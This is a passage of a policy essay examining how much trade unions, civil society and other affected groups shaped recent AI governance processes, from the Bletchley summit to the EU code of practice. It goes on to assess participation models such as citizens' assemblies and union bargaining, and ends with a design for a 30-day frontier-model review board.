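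The official guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), partly supports them. It names 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry and related fields, 27 governments besides the host, and seven international organisations. Civil society was represented by groups including the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had both backed the letter. But the list includes no trade unions, and although Kenya's government is on it, no one is listed specifically to represent the Kenyans who filter violent material for AI companies.

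Limited space was one reason most of the signatories could not come. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had said that a small venue and a tight focus meant about 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The limit does not explain why organisers included 40 industry bodies but no union. Half of those bodies were American, by the count in UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

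The UK government also counted 24 events before the summit where hundreds of people and organisations gave their views. Its six partners were two national academies, a technology trade body, a network for company founders, the Alan Turing Institute and the national standards body. People at these events raised concerns about bias, job losses and complicated rules that would favour large companies. However, ministers had published the summit's five objectives and decided to concentrate on frontier models a few weeks earlier, so participants who thought hiring software mattered more could say so, but it was too late to change the main subject.

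The summit gave some attention to present harms. According to a UK government summary, one roundtable discussed threats to democracy, civil rights and equality, and the declaration that governments issued on the first day mentioned bias and privacy. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether campaigners influenced that wording, though a letter sent two days beforehand is unlikely to have had much effect.

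### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its member governments let outsiders into the early work and then closed the drafting to them, so it is partly possible to compare what outsiders gained under each arrangement.

A Council of Europe expert committee did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, civil society observers took part in all the committee's meetings and won substantial progress, though not everything they wanted. A new committee then took over to negotiate the text. In September 2022 it handed the drafting to a group made up only of countries that might sign. According to Statewatch, the news site Euractiv reported, citing anonymous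 sources, that the United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) shows that four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept the group closed. The chair instead promised a full meeting before and after each drafting session. Observers would receive the new text and the reasons for it within a few days, and could propose changes.

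Hoxtell (2025) interviewed participants for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that this arrangement worked less well than it sounds on paper. The committee classified the drafting group's documents, so observers could not easily ask their own members for comments. Observers also had little time to respond, and often repeated their written points aloud to make sure governments had noticed them.

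The drafting group excluded companies too. The Council of Europe (2024) counts 68 observers from civil society and industry together, and Hoxtell lists Meta, Microsoft and IBM among the businesses that took part. The companies soon said little because they could see that the treaty would not create new direct obligations for them, so being excluded from the drafting group hurt them much less than it hurt the campaigners.

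Even so, civil society groups changed the text. Hoxtell credits them with helping to win Article 16, which requires countries to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty exempts national security activities, but the groups secured wording that these should respect international human rights law. They also got language on environmental assessments into the official commentary. They did this by commenting on drafts and arguing in the full meetings, and government officials told Hoxtell that the groups' arguments had influenced negotiating positions.

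The open stage probably helped shape Article 16 as well. The expert committee had already recommended a method for assessing the effects of AI systems, and by January 2023 the chair was proposing a general duty to carry out such assessments. Groups that had been attending since 2019 could therefore defend an existing idea, which is much easier than introducing a new one after drafting has begun.

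They failed to get the treaty to cover private companies in the same way as public authorities. It covers public authorities and the companies that act for them, but lets each country decide how to deal with other companies. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software may therefore gain nothing from it. ECNL, a group that works on nonprofit law, had publicised an open letter with 130 signatories against this exemption and the one for national security. PACE, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole".

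Even with a place in the drafting group, the campaigners might still have lost the disputes over companies and national security, since they had a powerful ally in each. The European Commission, which was in the group, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, but it lost to the United States, which had support from Canada, Japan and Britain. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) cites media reports that Israel also wanted to leave companies out. The United States did side with the campaigners in wanting the treaty to apply to national security, but the EU and other states refused.

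ECNL complained in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* that negotiators had "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid blanket exemptions. This is harsher than Hoxtell's account, but the two are compatible because ECNL judged the treaty by the campaigners' main demands, and the campaigners made gains on smaller ones.

### The EU's code of practice

Frontier developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the code's wording affects them more directly than the treaty's does. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 people took part.

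Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting process using interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the companies building general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of the companies listed were American, and these fifteen included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

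The other 350 or so organisations, which included European businesses and universities as well as campaigners, went to larger online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards.

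Civil society groups were invited at the start, but their one chance for a proper conversation was a workshop of their own after the third draft, when the main choices had already been made. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports a European Commission spokesman's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description, in which it invited model providers to dedicated workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. Meeting the companies was sensible, since they know which measures they can carry out, but that doesn't explain why civil society had to wait for the third draft. Jimmy Farrell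 of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every covered developer had to assess. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The experts may have had their own legal reasons for the change, but such a close match between request and result is better evidence of influence than most lobbying leaves. The third draft also weakened copyright duties. For example, it replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk.

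Some changes in the final version, published in July 2025, went the other way. Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told IAPP that he and other drafters of the Act had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that the companies had also "obtained important concessions". Developers must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for dangers in a model. But discrimination is not among the four risks they must assess in every case, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

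Outside groups had campaigned for much of what Benifei described, but elected politicians had the power to press the Commission for it. WITNESS, a human rights group, considered the final code a significant step but criticised the Commission's closed-door work with industry. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the process.

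The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had recently won a Microsoft partner award. The consultants collected questions and summarised written comments, so bias in their summaries could have mattered, but the investigation doesn't show any. The two groups took their concerns about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

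Civil society groups disagreed about the process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised it as inclusive but said its pace and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. A charity with only one person following the code might have been unable to meet the same deadline as Google. Reporters Without Borders walked out before the end. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though their presence might make the result look more legitimate than it was.

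### Technical standards for the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, depend heavily on technical standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write most of these standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers.

Small choices in a standard can decide who has grounds to complain. Suppose hiring software recommends 30 of every 100 white applicants and 24 of every 100 equally qualified Black applicants. The second rate is 80% of the first, so the software passes if the standard requires at least 80% and fails if it requires 90%. Rejected applicants have an interest in that threshold but are unlikely to hear of the meeting where it is set.

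Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about one in ten came from civil society. Taking part requires years of unpaid meetings, which a large company can treat as a business expense. The European Trade Union Confederation and a consumer body can send people to contribute, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

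These figures suggest that industry probably dominates, but they don't prove it. An engineer employed by a software company may argue for a strict test, and national bodies can reject what the engineers propose. Standards bodies don't routinely publish the drafts and comments that would show who prevailed.

### The American plan and its rival

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Anyone could reply until 15 March, and the government published 10,068 responses. In one letter, more than 400 people from film, television and music asked the administration not to weaken copyright for the benefit of AI companies.

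Anyone could comment on the plan, but the president had already set its purpose. In his executive order of 23 January, he called for a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI and told officials to remove policies that stood in the way. A nurse could suggest how hospitals should use AI within that aim, but if she objected to the aim itself, she was writing to officials who had orders to pursue it.

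The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. In it, officials promised retraining money and research on AI's effects on jobs, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when allocating some federal funds. This instruction partly met OpenAI's request for relief from state laws, but the administration already disliked regulation and may have needed no persuading. The plan left out copyright, which disappointed the artists as well as the companies that had asked the government to defend their right to train on copyrighted work. Officials did not say which comments had persuaded them of what, so the 10,000 responses give little evidence of anyone's influence.

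The day before the White House published its AI plan, more than 90 organisations, including unions and consumer, civil rights and environmental groups, released a People's AI Action Plan. They objected to letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules, and called for AI policy to put the public's wellbeing first. Their statement showed that a broad coalition rejected the administration's priorities, but it came far too late to change the White House plan. It was also a short set of principles with no design for a regulator or a licence, so officials could not have adopted it as an alternative text.

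### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It was much larger and easier to attend. The government asked for public suggestions on the agenda in 2025, members of the public could register to attend, and civil society groups spoke at some sessions.

This answers the complaint about closed doors better than Bletchley did, but people admitted to the exhibition halls could not necessarily comment on the leaders' declaration while governments could still change it. There seems to be no public account of which groups, if any, saw a draft or what they asked for. Attendance figures can't show whether the summit gave civil society real influence or only a hearing.

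### How strong is the pattern?

| Process | Access for people outside government and industry | Timing | Traceable change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate forums, 2023 | Nearly 40 of the first 108 guests from civil society; 15 union representatives among all 165 | Before the senators wrote their roadmap | No earlier draft to compare |
| UK summit, 2023 | 46 academic and civil society bodies, but no union | After ministers chose the subject | No public drafts |
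| Council of Europe treaty, 2019–2024 | Observers at full meetings, but not in the drafting group | From the start | Gains on impact assessments and national security wording; loss on companies |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Large online meetings; one workshop for civil society | From the start, but the workshop came after the third draft | Discrimination became optional; some rights and copyright provisions returned |
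| EU standards committee | About one member in ten from civil society | During drafting, without a vote for unions | Unknown |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Anyone could comment | After the president set the aim | Unknown |
| India summit, 2026 | Public registration and sessions | Unclear for the declaration | Unknown |

Leaving groups out entirely was the least common problem in these processes. Professional campaigners and academics took part in nearly all of them, though often in small numbers. The clearest omission was trade unions at Bletchley Park. The White House accord of September 2026 was even more exclusive, since only the president and technology executives signed it.

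Poor timing and unequal access are better documented. British ministers and the Trump administration each asked for views after deciding on the main aim, and the EU held several private workshops with developers before holding one with civil society. Governments with quite different politics made similar choices, which suggests the problem does not depend on one hostile administration. Officials under pressure to finish seem to talk first to the people whose cooperation they need.

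The evidence on influence is much more mixed. Outsiders got some of what they wanted in the treaty, and they lost other parts to governments rather than to companies. On the EU code, companies got a specific change they had requested, and politicians won back some of what had been lost. These two cases have the best public record of drafts or negotiations, so it would be rash to assume that outsiders achieved nothing in the others.

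These cases are also unrepresentative, because campaigners write reports about processes that anger them, and a consultation that satisfied everybody would leave fewer complaints to find. Guest lists give people's employers but not their experience, so they would not show that a union official had once moderated content or that a university researcher lived beside a data centre. The lists do suggest that people rarely attended *as* data labellers, rejected applicants or neighbours of a data centre, and that organisations spoke for these groups when anyone did. Almost none of these governments recorded how often those organisations had consulted the groups first.

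## Which ways of including affected groups have worked?

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they transfer to people who normally have little. Most of its examples came from Model Cities, a US federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What officials do |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Let residents run the programme |
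| 7. Delegated power | Give residents most of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Let residents advise, or sit on a board that can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Ask for opinions and promise nothing |
| 3. Informing | Tell residents about plans, with no way to reply |
| 2. Therapy | Treat residents' complaints as faults in the residents |
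| 1. Manipulation | Use residents' names to win support |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation nonparticipation. She called the next three tokenism, because officials at those levels can listen to people and then ignore them. In New Haven, for example, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, which an observer thought was "a little like asking who favors motherhood".

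Residents of Philadelphia got much further. They refused to endorse a 400-page application that the city had written without them, and the city then accepted their rewritten section on participation word for word. Their organisation gained five of the 11 seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to hire its own staff, and the right to hold up any plan until the city had negotiated with it. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents had demanded it.

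Giving affected people more power, which puts a process higher on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, doesn't guarantee a good decision. Arnstein took seriously the objections that community control might cost more, work less efficiently and let opportunists exploit their neighbours. Consultation, a lower rung, can still replace a useless plan with a better one. Planners in Denver thought that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

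### Public comment

Governments mostly consult people about AI by inviting written comments. *Lost in Translation* compares three attempts in 2023 and 2024. A US Commerce Department agency asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions about open-weight models and received 326 comments. Australia received 510 comments on its discussion paper about responsible AI, and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its national AI roadmap, received 73, and published the final roadmap six days after the deadline.

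*Lost in Translation* concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, where officials published a reply that matched people's concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group after commenters asked for specialist oversight. The American and Colombian governments acknowledged the comments but didn't show what they changed.

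Meetings can fail in the same way. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score calls to its child-abuse hotline, which helps staff decide which families to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official record of how the county adopted it. The county commissioned an ethical review and held six community meetings. Other researchers had documented affected families' challenge to the system, but no official document shows that the county received, considered or rejected it, so families could not learn from the record why their challenge had failed.

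An agency could show fairly easily how public input affected its decisions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to the decision it influenced. An agency could number the main proposals it receives and publish its reason for accepting or rejecting each one. It could still reject all of them, but a court, a journalist or a member of Congress could check its reasons.

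### Board seats and paid experts

A board seat gives members of an affected group a vote as well as a hearing, but they can lose every vote if they are in the minority. Arnstein warned that officials could pick a few "worthy" poor people for a board and easily outvote them. A 1994 reform in Germany provided a good test of minority seats. It let newly founded smaller corporations leave workers off their supervisory boards, while older ones had to keep a third of the seats for workers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining reported in 2021 that the seats had made no difference to wages. Worker directors may have helped in other ways.

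Voting rules matter as well as the number of seats. On the FDA's drug advisory committees, the consumer representative can vote and the industry representative can't. An AI standards board could copy this, so that developers could explain what is technically possible but not vote on their own obligations.

Someone who joins a board also needs help to check what the engineers say. Philadelphia's residents could hire and fire their own planners. When California regulates electricity prices, the utility must pay the reasonable legal and expert costs of a consumer group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision, and it recovers the money from its customers. Many other states employ a public advocate to argue for consumers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such advocates allowed electric utilities lower profits.

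This is probably the most useful model for technical rules. A union of data labellers is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether 100 tests for dangerous answers are enough, but a paid statistician could tell it in an afternoon. The expert may start to pursue a professional agenda, so the group needs the power to replace them.

### Randomly chosen citizens

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. Snohomish County in Washington State held one in spring 2026 about how the county should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, it was the first in the United States on AI policy. The organisers posted 15,000 invitations and planned for 40 members, and 29 residents took part. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*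 reports that they met for about 40 hours over three weekends. They made 35 recommendations on matters such as privacy, environmental effects and human oversight. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that councillors would consider making them law.

The assembly showed that ordinary residents can produce detailed AI policy in three weekends. Their proposals will change policy only if the council adopts them, and assemblies elsewhere have had mixed results. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter". His government then weakened many of them, and members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. The Irish assembly's work led to a referendum,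 whose result politicians couldn't quietly change, whereas the French members relied on the president's promise.

Random selection also represents the general public better than small groups. If 1% of a county's residents had lost a job or a benefit because of an automated system, a random panel of 29 would have a 75% chance (0.99^29) of including none of them. Organisers can reserve some places for people with direct experience and fill those places by lot.

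### Public input into how models behave

AI companies have used surveys and online voting to ask people how their chatbots should behave. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team found guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. OpenAI did not commit to any of the results, but it formed a team to build public input into its models.

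In August 2025 that research produced a more direct result. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people and the model agreed about 80% of the time and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% is a rough measure because the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences.

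OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The staff did not ask participants afterwards whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. Participants also had to read English, although they could explain their answers in their own language.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gave the public's words a more direct effect. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ideas. The researchers then sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed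 with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 30% of B agree with a statement, about 76% of all voters support it, but its score, found by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates, is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A second statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule. This method stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it can't protect a few data labellers whose votes are scattered across both groups.

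Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules. They had also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, some of whom may have had the strongest reasons to worry about it. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had used one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, in its Claude 3 models.

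Both projects changed how a product behaves, but neither company asked people whether to release the model, how much risk to accept or what to pay data workers. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because the companies chose the questions and could discard the answers. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) found a similar pattern in 131 participatory AI projects, mostly outside the big companies. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they had a role in model training in only 16 and in model development in only 9. The collection favours projects with good English-language records, so the true proportions may differ.

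### Bargaining by unions

The 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement gave affected people rules they could enforce. The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 writers, had asked the studios to regulate AI in its new contract. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The writers then went on strike for 148 days.

Under the three-year contract that followed, a studio can't count AI as a writer or require a writer to use it. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to rework, it must say so, and can't use the draft as a reason to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't. The union's members approved the contract with 99% of the vote.

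The studios moved from offering a conversation to accepting binding rules because the strike was costing them money. A union can also take a breach to arbitration, so a writer doesn't have to rely on a studio's goodwill. But someone still has to enforce the contract. Nurses at Montefiore also won safeguards against AI by striking, and their union now says the hospital has broken them.

Bargaining works less well for people who can't stop the work. A rejected job applicant has no labour to withhold. Data labellers can withhold theirs, but a contractor can often move the work to another country. Unions also bargain for their own members, so a screenwriters' contract doesn't protect people who live beside a data centre.

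### AIDS activists and drug trials

People with AIDS had less economic power than the screenwriters, yet in the late 1980s they changed how the US government tested drugs. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 175 of them. Members of ACT UP, an activist group formed in 1987, had also taught themselves virology and trial design. As Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996), they argued that rigid trials were bad science as well as cruel. Patients who feared they were getting a placebo shared their pills, secretly took other drugs or dropped out, which spoiled the results.

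Officials accepted much of this. From 1989, people who couldn't join a trial of the drug ddI could still get it, and more than 20,000 did. The FDA also approved a treatment for a deadly form of pneumonia based on data from trials run by community doctors. The federal network of AIDS trials opened its meetings to activists and gave patients' representatives votes on its committees. The activists had begun by protesting, were later consulted, and eventually shared in some decisions.

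The activists could do this partly because they knew things the scientists needed to know, such as why patients were dropping out. But many of the leading activists were educated white men, and women and drug users with AIDS had to fight separately for attention. The activists also came to disagree about how fast drugs should be approved. In 1994, some who had once demanded faster approvals infuriated others by urging the FDA to wait for better evidence on a new drug, saquinavir. A regulator that had listened only to the first protesters would have missed this disagreement.

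AI data workers may know a lot about the safety labels they produce, but many live in a different country from the regulator and can't speak freely about their work.

### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives workers and employers votes on international law. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can oppose her own government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes.

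Suppose 100 countries attend and all 400 delegates vote. A convention needs 267 votes. If every employer opposes it, the governments and workers can still pass it by 300 to 100. But if both delegates from 17 governments join the employers, the convention gets only 266 votes and fails. Neither employers nor workers can block a convention alone, but either group can with a modest number of allies, so everyone has a reason to negotiate.

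In 2011 the ILO voted 396 to 16 to adopt a convention for domestic workers, who had long had fewer legal rights than other employees. The convention gives them at least 24 consecutive hours of rest a week, but it binds only the 40 or so countries that have ratified it. Workers' delegates to the ILO come from each country's most representative unions, so people without a union depend on others to raise their concerns.

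An AI oversight body could use the same structure for rules on data work. For rules on pathogens, it would have to decide who would represent the people affected, in place of workers, because a safety failure could kill anyone.

### Objections to participation

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people in to make its decisions look legitimate while keeping its power. They added that machine learning already depends on the participation of millions of people, including those who label images for little or no money, and that more involvement of that kind would only add to the exploitation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) likewise notes that an organisation can select the input it likes while keeping control of the agenda.

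The evidence from Allegheny County and the French assembly counts against participation that commits officials to nothing, but the writers' contract shows that participation can bind a powerful industry. Before a consultation starts, its organisers should be asked what they will have to do if participants disagree with them. If they won't have to do anything, they should describe the consultation as a survey. Organisers should also pay participants for their time.

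Participation can also be slow. The ILO normally debates a convention at two annual conferences, while developers release new frontier models every few months. The delay does little harm if people settle the general rules in advance and officials apply them to each model, so that releases don't have to wait for a public vote.

Including affected people is harder when the evidence has to stay secret. Nobody should publish the prompts that make a model explain how to grow a pathogen, and a panel of 60 strangers can't keep them secret. But a government can give a few outsiders security clearance. Since 2015, the US court that approves surveillance in secret has been able to appoint cleared lawyers to argue for privacy, so that someone in the room has the job of disagreeing with the government. These lawyers can't tell the public what they have seen, so the public has to trust them.

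Organised advocates could also capture the process, much as companies can, because a well-funded campaign group can attend meetings that a data labeller with two jobs has to miss. Asking advocates whom they have consulted and setting fixed terms for board members both help. Drawing some members by lot helps even more, because no group can choose them in advance. But staff and experts can lead randomly chosen members more easily, which is a good reason to combine them with people who have a constituency and their own advisers.

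### Proposals for a representative AI regulator

Several writers in 2026 wanted to build public participation into AI regulation. Austin argues that any system must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should define values and priorities, while experts carry them out and handle matters such as national security.

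Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, cites Taiwan, where trust in the government reportedly rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it introduced digital consultation. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic well, so consultation can't explain the whole rise. But having the public set priorities and experts act on them seems sound, provided that the experts have to explain any departure from those priorities.

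In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of governments and AI laboratories, set the pace of development. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make such assemblies part of international AI governance and has sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue. A global assembly would include people whom the US government ignores, but no government has agreed to follow its decisions.

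*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the public no special role. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards on a fixed cycle, using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. The fixed cycle would still help people participate, because they would know when the regulator was going to reconsider its rules and could prepare.

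### A worked design for a 30-day review

Suppose Congress lets a regulator refuse a frontier model and gives it 30 days to review each one, the maximum under Hassabis's plan. Nobody could convene a citizens' panel in that time, or safely show it the most dangerous results. But the public can take part in many of the important choices, because the regulator has to make them before any model arrives.

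| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks the review covers | The board, after hearing a citizens' panel and public comments | Every two years |
| How much risk is acceptable | The board, after hearing the panel | Every two years |
| Which models are large enough to review | The board, on technical advice | Every year |
| Who sits on the board | Congress fixes the seats; outside groups nominate some members | In the law |
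| What happens if the review is late | Congress | In the law |
| Which dangerous prompts to use | Cleared testers | Before and during the review |
| Whether a model meets the standard | The regulator, on the cleared testers' findings | Within 30 days |

The panel would have 60 paid members and meet for six days. Organisers would draw 45 members at random from the population and 15 at random from people with direct experience, such as data workers, people whom automated systems have rejected and people who live near data centres. At $250 a day each, their pay would total $90,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of testing a frontier model.

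Members of such a panel could weigh the main trade-off in setting acceptable risk, between a stricter limit and a longer test, without seeing any dangerous answers, even though the subject sounds technical. To check a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as in the earlier example of a pathogen test. For a limit of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. If specialists can read 2,000 answers a day, checking the looser limit takes a day and a half, while checking the stricter one takes 15 days, half of the review.

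Experts would have to explain what those numbers mean. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Scientists can calculate these odds, but they have no special authority to decide how long everyone else should wait for a safer model. A panel that understood the odds might accept the looser limit if the developer blocked users who kept trying, or might decide that the stricter test was worth two more weeks.

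The board would have nine voting members: four technical experts, three people nominated by organisations of affected groups, and two former members of the panel. Developers would attend and speak but not vote. A standard would need six votes, so neither the four experts nor the other five members could pass one alone. If the board rejected a recommendation from the panel, it would have to publish its reasons within 60 days.

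When a developer submitted a model, cleared testers would spend the first 20 days testing it against these standards. They would then show their findings to the developer and to a public advocate, who would also be a cleared expert. The three board members nominated by affected groups could hire and dismiss the advocate. The advocate could object that the testers had run too few tests or ignored a risk on the list, but couldn't change the standard for one model. By day 30 the regulator would publish its decision, the number of tests and as much of its reasoning as it safely could. To guard against the conflicts of interest that Nguyen and colleagues warned of, the advocate and the board members would serve fixed terms and couldn't work for a developer for some years afterwards.

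Testers might also find a danger that isn't on the list. To handle that, Congress could copy the emergency power in ARI's plan, under which an order to stop a model lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

This design would help the woman who filters violent material for one of the developers only if Congress let the board set rules for contractors as well as models. Inspectors could then check her working conditions once a year, outside the 30-day review, and fine the company without delaying a safe model. An organisation of data workers could nominate one of the three board members who represent affected groups, even if most of its own members lived in Kenya. If Congress limited the board to catastrophic risks, she could still report rushed labelling, which would give the testers a reason to check the filter, but her pay and counselling would still depend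 on a union contract or a labour law.
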